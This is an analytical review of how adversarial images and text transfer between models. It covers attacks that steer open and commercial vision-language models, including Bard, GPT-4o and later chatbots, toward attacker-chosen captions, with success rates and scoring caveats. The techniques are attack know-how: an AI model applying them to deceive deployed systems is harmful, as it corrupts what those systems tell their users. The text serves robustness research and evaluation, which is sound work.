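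A failed transfer supports much weaker conclusions than a successful one. The networks in Nakkiran's experiment shared enough features for one attack to reach a targeted transfer rate of 52.1%, but a different attack with the same budget reached only 0.8%. An example can fail because the attack exploited a bug, because the destination model gave more weight to another class's features in the same image, or because a shared feature raised the target's logit by too little. The best rate achieved by any attack is therefore a better guide to what two models share than a typical attack's rate, though even the best rate may understate how much they share.

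The relabelling experiment could help to diagnose why targeted examples fail to transfer. Researchers could label the failed examples with their target classes and train a new network with the destination model's architecture on them. If that network classified clean images well, the perturbations must have contained features that the architecture can learn, and the original destination model had either not learned them or given them too little weight.

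## Experiments on open vision-language and language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer as free text, so an attacker can aim for something much more particular than a class label. Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder f turns the picture I into vectors, usually one for each small patch. A projector M converts them into the kind of vector that the language model L uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question T and writes the answer:

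y = L( M( f(I) ), T )

Many of the encoders come from CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Because CLIP encoders are public, researchers often compute a perturbation on one of them and then give the perturbed picture to a vision-language model. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide this transfer into two steps. The perturbation must first change the output of the vision-language model's own encoder, and that change must then carry through the projector and language model to the text.

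### Kinds of target for generated text

The table lists an attacker's possible goals from the least to the most specific.

| Goal | What counts as success | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | The caption or answer is wrong | Fall in accuracy or caption quality, or another model's verdict |
| A chosen embedding | An encoder's vector for the picture is close to its vector for a target text or picture | Cosine similarity |
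| A chosen meaning | The generated text means roughly what the attacker wanted | Similarity of text encodings, or another model's verdict |
| An exact string | The generated text matches the target word for word | Share of exact matches |

An attack can match the embedding without producing the caption, because the projector and the language model come between the two. It can also convey the chosen meaning in different words. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the target was a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911 and the destination model described a pencil drawing of a sports car. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the output must match the target string exactly or only its meaning.

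### Steering captions from CLIP-type encoders

Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried to make six open models produce chosen captions. They paired each ImageNet photograph with a random caption from COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. They then computed perturbations on public encoders such as CLIP and BLIP, with 100 steps and a budget of 8, half the usual 16. One version of the attack raises

f(x′) · g(t)

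where f and g are the source's image and text encoders and t is the target caption. The other version first has an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw a picture xₜ of the caption, and then raises

f(x′) · f(xₜ)

The researchers asked the destination models what the altered pictures showed. They scored each answer by how similar its CLIP text encoding was to that of the target caption, averaged over five text encoders. The scores in the last column do not measure transfer alone, because the attack also refined the picture by repeatedly querying the destination model.

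| Destination | Clean picture | Matched to caption | Matched to generated picture | With queries as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

These scores measure how similar the output is to the target text, not how often the attack succeeds. An answer about the unaltered picture scores around 0.4 even though it is unrelated to the target, and identical texts would score 1. On BLIP, the better attack covers 55% of the distance between those two scores. This could mean that about half the captions match the target fully and the rest not at all, or that most captions move about halfway toward it. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, the attack covers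 only 2% to 3% of the distance.

In the last column, queries raised Img2Prompt's score from 0.476 to 0.791 within the same budget. So images that produce something close to the target caption exist within that budget, but the attack did not find them using the source encoders. Targeted attacks on image classifiers face the same difficulty.

Higher similarity on the source model again did not mean better transfer. On one CLIP encoder, matching the caption directly raised the similarity between picture and caption from 0.142 to 0.570, well above the 0.313 for a generated picture of that caption. Matching the generated picture reached only 0.302 but transferred better to all six models. Zhao, Pang and colleagues suspect that matching the caption directly overfits. The direct method's scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are the same to three decimals on all five text encoders, so one of those rows is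 probably a copying error, but matching the generated picture also transferred better to the other four models.

These perturbations had no visible connection to the target caption, unlike the large perturbations that showed traces of the target object in classifier experiments. Adding random noise made the target meaning fade gradually. In one example, the model first captioned a perturbed picture of sunflowers as a red and black bird on a branch. With some noise, the caption described the bird sitting on a sunflower, and with more noise it described only the sunflowers.

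Two later papers, *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) and *SGHA-Attack* (2026), also pursue targeted transfer to vision-language models.

### Causing any wrong caption

Zhao, Pang and colleagues ran only targeted attacks, so their experiment has no untargeted rate to compare with these scores. The nearest comparison is an experiment by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who ran eight untargeted attacks from a CLIP encoder, also with 100 steps and a nominal budget of 8. They asked the destination models to describe photographs from Flickr30k, and another vision-language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

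| Destination | Weakest attack | Best earlier attack | Grounding-driven attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 17.6% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 13.4% | 31.6% | 41.2% |

Untargeted attacks spoiled up to about half of LLaVA's captions, whereas the targeted attack moved its average similarity to the target by 0.012. This is consistent with targeted attacks transferring less often, but the results can't be used to measure the gap because the two papers used different pictures, different scores and probably different versions of LLaVA.

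The judged success rates may also be too high. On LLaVA, the weakest attack left the average similarity between the caption and the clean picture almost unchanged (0.3153, compared with 0.3151 without an attack), yet the judge counted 17.6% of its examples as successes. Some captions may have become worse while others improved, but the judge may also have counted harmless changes of wording. Running the judge on two captions of the same clean picture would show how often that happens.

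The grounding-driven attack has a further advantage. It starts from a caption of the clean picture, finds the patches that CLIP associates with that caption, and allows larger changes there. With its default settings, the limit for a pixel is

0.2 · ε + 0.8 · ε · (relevance of the pixel / average relevance)

With ε at 8, a pixel of twice the average relevance could change by up to 14.4, unless the program clips the changes afterwards. The average limit over the picture is still 8, but the other attacks could not change any pixel by more than 8.

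Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made universal untargeted perturbations, each of which has to work on every picture. Their method lowers the similarity between the encodings of the altered and clean pictures, averaged over several CLIP encoders. At each step, it selects a few encoders from a larger pool, favouring those that the perturbation has fooled least. None of the destination models' encoders was in the pool, and the perturbation budget was 12.

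The table shows how much one perturbation reduced the CIDEr score of COCO captions, as a percentage of the clean score. CIDEr measures caption quality by agreement with human-written captions.

| Destination | One source encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
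| BLIP-2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |

The size of the pool of source encoders matters more than how encoders are chosen from it. On nine other CLIP encoders, used as classifiers, the average success rate rose from 48.4% with one source encoder to 69.2% with a pool of 16. Choosing from that pool at random gave 66.9%.

Huang and colleagues also made targeted versions, which make the altered picture's encoding more similar to that of a chosen text. They show one of these steering a model's answer towards the chosen description, but they put the targeted success rates in an appendix because the earlier attacks in their comparison were all untargeted. The main results of these three papers therefore do not give both targeted and untargeted rates for the same pictures, models and budget.

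### Whether a shared image encoder explains transfer

*Robust CLIP* (2024) offers the clearest evidence that the encoder matters for transfer. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP encoders, but their language models and the modules connecting them to the encoder differ. Untargeted adversarial images made on either model with a perturbation budget of 4 also damaged the other model's captions. The attacks failed to transfer when the receiving model used a CLIP encoder trained to resist adversarial perturbations. However, such an encoder resists small perturbations in general, so this failure does not show that transfer requires similar encoders.

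Untargeted attacks do not require an identical encoder. The perturbations of Huang and colleagues worked on four vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool. Similarity to the source may still help, since the grounding-driven attack succeeded more often on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, than on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues treat as less similar.

The encoder's design matters as well as its training. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on transformer-based ones, while those made on transformer-based encoders transferred to convolutional ones. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, which was also trained to match images with text, had some resistance to adversarial images made on CLIP.

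A related encoder does not seem to be enough for targeted captions to transfer. Zhao, Pang and colleagues made adversarial images with CLIP-type encoders, but the images had little effect on LLaVA. Their experiment is a weak test of the explanation because the paper doesn't specify which encoder they used to attack each model. The high score on BLIP, for example, could be due to using a BLIP encoder as the source.

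Zhang, Bai and colleagues found one possible reason for LLaVA's weak response. They compared the patches that received the most attention in a CLIP encoder with those that received the most when LLaVA wrote its answer. For the top 20% of patches, the overlap (intersection over union) was 0.112, about the same as the 0.11 expected from two random selections. Attention maps are an imperfect guide to what an answer depends on, but an attack on the encoder alone may put the target's features in patches that the language model barely uses. An untargeted attack is less affected because it can damage many patches without adding anything coherent.

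A direct test would be to train several vision-language models that differ only in their image encoders, then attack them all with adversarial examples made on one source model. For each model, researchers would measure how often the examples cause any error and how often they produce the chosen caption.

### Perturbing the input and perturbing activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why text attacks meant to defeat safety training often transfer between models but image attacks apparently do not. They distinguish between data-space attacks, which change the input, and representation-space attacks, which change a network's internal activations directly. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer, while representation-space attacks transfer only if the two networks arrange their activations similarly.

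Their mathematical example uses two networks with identical outputs. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a vector of activations and w contains the weights of the last layer. The second transforms the activations by an invertible matrix and adjusts its last layer to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

The product w̃ · φ̃(x) equals w · φ(x), so both networks give the same output for every input. But if an attacker adds the same δ to each network's activations, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

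If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the strongest attack on the first network has R times as much effect on the second, where R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its absolute value averages about √(2/(πH)) for H activations. With 512 activations, the attack has on average about 3.5% of the intended effect on the second network, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

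This example cannot explain the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer. Its two networks compute the same function, so every data-space attack transfers perfectly, with or without a target. The gap arises when attacks change the input and the networks compute different functions. Feature attacks on image classifiers are also data-space attacks, because they use intermediate activations to choose a perturbation but still add it to the image.

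Gupta and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 CIFAR-10 images from one class and computed a single perturbation to move them all to another class, either in the images or in the activations of one layer. They counted a success only when a network predicted the chosen class. Perturbations of the images worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well, while perturbations of the activations mostly failed to transfer. Perturbations of the first layer's activations were a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had diverged least there.

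The image perturbations were very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget, 0.25, is about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest, 1.0, lets the attack replace the whole picture. The high targeted transfer rate is therefore little evidence of how often targeted attacks transfer with perturbations of ordinary size.

Representation-space attacks transferred between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the average similarity was below 0.05 and the attacks mostly failed.

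Gupta and colleagues apply the distinction to vision-language models by treating text as the language model's true input and a picture as a disturbance of its activations. Consistent with this, no two of the models they compared had similar activations for pictures just after the projector. Models built on the same language model had similar activations again in the last layer.

The untargeted images in *Robust CLIP* transferred between models with different projectors, so the analogy is too broad if it means that altered images cannot transfer. The two findings may differ because the attacks sought different kinds of error. If a perturbation makes the encoder's output misleading, any projector will pass on misleading information, and the caption will probably be wrong. But if an attacker fits a perturbation through one projector to obtain a specific output, there is no reason to expect that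 output through another. None of these studies tested this directly by varying the target while keeping the projectors fixed.

### Discrete tokens in language models

A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector for each token, and an attacker can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that matches no token. A text attack therefore has to replace whole tokens instead of taking hundreds of small steps, as an image attack can.

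The gradient can still help an attacker choose the jump. Replacing a token with vector e by one with vector e′ changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∇J

This estimate becomes less reliable as the distance between the two vectors grows. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) describes one earlier attack that uses gradients to choose tokens and another that perturbs the word vectors and then moves to the nearest word. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes a third, which uses the gradient only to decide what to insert, remove or modify, and where. A replacement must also preserve the meaning. Changing "slow" to "fast" in a restaurant review may change the classifier's answer, but the correct answer changes too.

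The final step, converting perturbed vectors into real tokens, also affects transfer. A perturbed vector has meaning only inside the model that supplied it, so an attack that stops there is a representation-space attack. Once the attacker converts the vector into words, any other model can receive the same text, although the conversion may weaken the attack.

Untargeted examples transfer between text classifiers. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), the attacks replaced words in Yelp reviews with synonyms. The altered reviews transferred moderately to other models, which were less accurate on them than on the originals or on reviews with random replacements. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports success rates above 80% when examples made for BERT, a pretrained transformer, were tested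 on TextCNN, a convolutional network, and vice versa.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer between every pair in a pool of classifiers and searched for a small ensemble whose adversarial examples would fool the others. From those examples they derived general rules for replacing words, which they also used to find biases in the training data. If one replacement misleads many classifiers, those classifiers have probably learned the same association between a word and a class, much as image classifiers can share a non-robust feature.

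These transfer results count any error. *Reversible Jump Attack* also targets a chosen class, by raising that class's probability instead of lowering the true class's, but tests this separately from transfer. Direct comparisons of targeted and untargeted transfer between text classifiers are hard to find. They would need a task with more than two classes, which rules out sorting reviews into positive and negative.

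## Tests on commercial systems

Researchers who test transfer between public networks know the destination model's architecture and training data, even if the attack doesn't use them. Companies that sell image recognition or chatbots seldom disclose either, and their systems may use different labels from the source model or answer in free text. Success on such a system shows that targeted transfer doesn't depend on researchers picking a convenient destination model.

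Early tests on commercial systems used only about 100 images, and people had to decide whether a returned label was close enough to the target class. A provider can change its system at any time, so a later team may be unable to repeat the test. Researchers also can't check whether the provider built its system on the public network they attacked.

### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, with the adversarial images they had already tried on public networks. They sent the service the 100 clean photographs and judged its labels correct. They then sent 200 untargeted and 200 targeted examples, half of each kind generated using VGG-16 and half using an ensemble of four networks.

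Clarifai returns several labels per picture from its own list, which differs from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged by eye whether the labels were irrelevant to the true class and whether any came close to the target. When the target class was "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, the labels for one altered picture included "Buddha" and "temple". For a picture aimed at "bee eater", a bird, they included "ornithology" and "beak".

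Zhao and colleagues, who had compared loss functions on public networks, ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision. They used 100 images that the service had labelled correctly, four source models of different designs, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. They counted an attack as hitting its target if the target class was among the ten labels returned, and as causing an error if the true class was not. They treated classes with similar meanings as the same class.

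The table gives both rates for the targeted examples and the ratio between them. The 95% ranges are rough because they were calculated as if the two rates in each row were independent, and they cover only sampling error.

| Service | Attack | Any error | Near or at the target | Ratio | 95% range of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 28.5 | 7–114 |
| Clarifai | Four networks | 76% | 18% | 4.2 | 2.7–6.5 |
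| Google Cloud Vision | Four networks, cross-entropy | 51% | 7% | 7.3 | 3.5–15 |
| Google Cloud Vision | Four networks, Po+Trip | 44% | 8% | 5.5 | 2.7–11 |
| Google Cloud Vision | Four networks, logit loss | 51% | 18% | 2.8 | 1.8–4.5 |

The ratio of 28.5 is based on only two hits among 100 images. With a sample of that size, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%, and a measured rate of 18% with a true rate from about 12% to 27%. Errors were clearly more common than hits, but the sample is too small to estimate the ratio precisely.

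All the error rates in the table come from targeted examples. Liu and colleagues report only that "most" of the untargeted examples transferred to Clarifai. Untargeted examples would probably have produced higher error rates on both services, so the table may understate the gap between the two kinds of attack.

Examples made from VGG-16 alone produced the target class on Clarifai about as rarely as on the public networks. The ensemble examples hit the target less often on Clarifai (18%) than on the held-out ResNet-152 (38%), which shared its design with two networks in the ensemble. The ensemble images also had a larger root mean square change than the VGG-16 images (about 31 compared with 24), which may explain part of the rise in errors from 57% to 76%. The larger change is less likely to explain the rise in target hits, because larger single-source perturbations had barely improved targeted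 transfer between public networks.

On Google Cloud Vision, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the logit loss left the error rate at 51% but raised the targeted success rate from 7% to 18%. The 11-point difference has a 95% range of about 2 to 20 points. The logit loss therefore seems to keep its advantage on a system whose design the researchers did not know, where it mainly changed which wrong answer the service gave.

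### Scoring when the labels do not match

The ten-label rule makes the gap look smaller than the usual rule would. An image counts as a targeted success if the target class appears anywhere in the list, but as an error only if the true class is absent. If the list contains both classes, the image is a targeted success but not an error. The targeted rate could therefore exceed the error rate, which is impossible when a classifier gives a single answer.

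Other scoring rules would give other ratios. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision had to remove the original picture's three highest-ranked labels. That attack repeatedly queried the service, so its success rate doesn't measure transfer, but the same rule could be used to score transferred images. An image could then count as a success even if the true class remained lower in the list under a different name, which Zhao and colleagues' rule would count as a failure.

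Free-text answers are also harder to score, because a description can be partly right. A caption might name the original object, add the target object and get the background wrong. The scoring rule determines whether that counts as an error, a targeted success, both or neither.

### Bard and other chatbots in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested the Bard chatbot between 10 and 15 September 2023, soon after it began to accept pictures. They asked Bard to describe 100 images altered within a perturbation budget of 16. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Mistakes about colour, number or background did not count.

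Bard described all the clean pictures correctly, apart from one that it refused to process. One attack altered each picture to push its encoding away from that of the clean picture on three public image encoders, including CLIP's, and 22% of the altered pictures made Bard name the wrong main object. A second attack tried to make three open vision-language models produce a chosen sentence, and 10% of its pictures caused the same error in Bard.

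The targeted attack's 10% counts every wrong description, whether or not it matched the target sentence. Dong and colleagues used a target because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less likely might only lead the model to another. If the target sentences described different objects from those in the pictures, the targeted transfer rate was at most 10% and could have been zero. The two attacks also used different source models, so the difference between 22% and 10% can't be attributed to the target alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, which would favour the attack on the encoders.

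The same 100 images from the encoder attack gave very different results on other chatbots:

| System | Wrong main object | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, tested 13 October 2023 | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

Refusals make it harder to compare error rates between systems. Bing Chat declined to describe 30 images because it detected noise in them, and it was wrong about 26 of the 70 it did describe (37%). Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher error rate partly to the fact that it often gives vague descriptions where Bing Chat would refuse. Some of the difference between systems therefore reflects how they respond to perturbed images rather than how well the perturbation transfers.

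Using several source encoders helped, as it had with classifiers. In a smaller test on 20 images, attacks on a single encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, attacks on two encoders fooled it on two or three images, and the attack on all three encoders fooled it on four.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports another untargeted test, in which GPT-4 correctly classified 1,160 of 2,629 adversarial CIFAR-10 images made on a different classifier. A clean baseline is needed to interpret the 56% error rate, because it includes any mistakes that GPT-4 would have made on the clean versions of these very small images. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt that some images might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%.

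### High targeted rates from open encoders

Reported success rose sharply in 2025. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called M-Attack on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.0 and two versions of Claude. GPT-4o's descriptions of 95% of the altered pictures met the paper's similarity threshold for the target.

Li and colleagues examined earlier attacks that failed on commercial models and found that the perturbations lacked clear detail from the target image. These perturbations either had no effect on a model's output or made it identify something other than the target. M-Attack puts more recognisable detail from the target image into the perturbation, which fits the evidence from classifiers that visible target patterns transfer well.

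*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tested whether one perturbation could steer many pictures towards the same target. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) On GPT-4o, the perturbations succeeded on 85.5% of the pictures used to compute them and on 61.7% of new ones. Their success on new pictures suggests that the perturbations themselves carry much of the target's content, as universal perturbations for classifiers do. The 24-percentage-point drop suggests that they also overfit to the pictures used to compute them.

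Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition with 1,000 randomly chosen target pictures from COCO. Most attacks used the same five open-source models, including three CLIP encoders, with 300 steps and a budget of 16.

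The researchers scored an attack by asking the destination model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a rating of at least 0.5 as success, which Jia and colleagues take to mean that the altered picture appears to share the target's main subject. Because the same model writes both descriptions, nobody has to match one list of labels to another.

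The table gives average targeted success rates in percent. The six closed models are two versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column covers five newer models, which the researchers tested in August 2026.

| Attack | Six open models | Six closed models | Five newer closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| M-Attack | 59.2 | 34.8 | – |
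| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| MPCAttack | 78.5 | 58.9 | 45.2 |
| Jia and colleagues' attack | 86.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

Jia and colleagues' attack matches the target picture both as a whole and in groups of small patches, and varies brightness and colour at random. Among the newer models, its success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and was 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. With 1,000 pairs of pictures, sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so these differences are real for this set. Their cause is unknown, because outsiders can't compare the companies' image encoders with those of the source models.

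Results from smaller samples could be misleading. In additional tests on 100 pairs, the attack averaged 85.5% on the six closed models, 10.5 percentage points higher than on the full set. Those pairs were probably easier, since M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points higher on 100 pairs. Otherwise, the increase might suggest that the researchers had tuned the attack to those pictures, because they had used sets of 100 pairs to choose its settings.

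The altered pictures also remained effective after some processing. Compressing them as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced the average from 85.5% to 80.3%, while DISCO, a learned method for cleaning images, reduced it to 58.7%. By comparison, in Sharma and colleagues' contest tests, random resizing and padding almost eliminated the success of a ten-step targeted attack.

### How much of the rise comes from the scoring

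Reported success rates depend heavily on how closely the description has to match the target. Li and colleagues reported 95% on GPT-4o when they counted a similarity above 0.3 as a success, but 13% when the description had to contain every keyword assigned to the target picture.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) retested M-Attack at stricter thresholds. The next table combines these results with those of Li and of Jia.

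| Similarity required | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% (Li and colleagues) | – |
| 0.5 | – | 21.9% (Jia and colleagues) |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The rows come from different tests, so part of the drop may reflect different pictures or source models. But for GPT-5.4, both papers report an average similarity of about 0.255, which suggests that their tests were similarly difficult. If so, most of the drop from 21.9% to 2.1% comes from the threshold.

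A threshold of 0.5 is low, but unrelated descriptions rarely pass it. In Jia and colleagues' test, Chain of Attack succeeded on at most 0.2% of pairs with any closed model. The threshold does allow partial matches, such as a description with the right subject in the wrong setting. A threshold of 0.3 allows weaker matches, and no comparable control is available to show how often unrelated descriptions pass it.

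A stricter similarity threshold is not always fairer, because a score of 0.9 may require the whole scene to match, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier names one object. The 0.5 rule is probably closest to the standard Liu, Zhao and their colleagues used for Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision. Under the 0.5 rule, M-Attack averaged 35% on closed models, well below its headline rate but still about twice the 18% on those two services. The comparison is rough because the systems, source models and targets all differed.

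Differences in scoring can't explain the progress among recent attacks, since Jia and colleagues scored M-Attack and their own attack the same way, and M-Attack got 34.8% while theirs got 75.0%. The improvement also holds at a stricter threshold of 0.8, where the new attack in the progressive-resolution paper reached 54.3% on GPT-4o and 17.7% on GPT-5.4, compared with 22.4% and 2.1% for M-Attack.

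These high targeted rates limit how far the overall error rate can exceed them. If every description that matches the target is also wrong about the original picture, Jia and colleagues' attack caused errors on at least 81.2% of images with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Since the error rate cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1.23 times the targeted rate. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it could be up to 1.8 times the targeted rate. At a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, the targeted rates would be lower and the possible gap wider.

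The assumption may fail for some pictures, because a description that mentions both the original subject and the target can still score above 0.5. Researchers could measure the gap directly by rating each description against both the target picture and the clean original, and by running an untargeted attack on the same pictures with the same budget.
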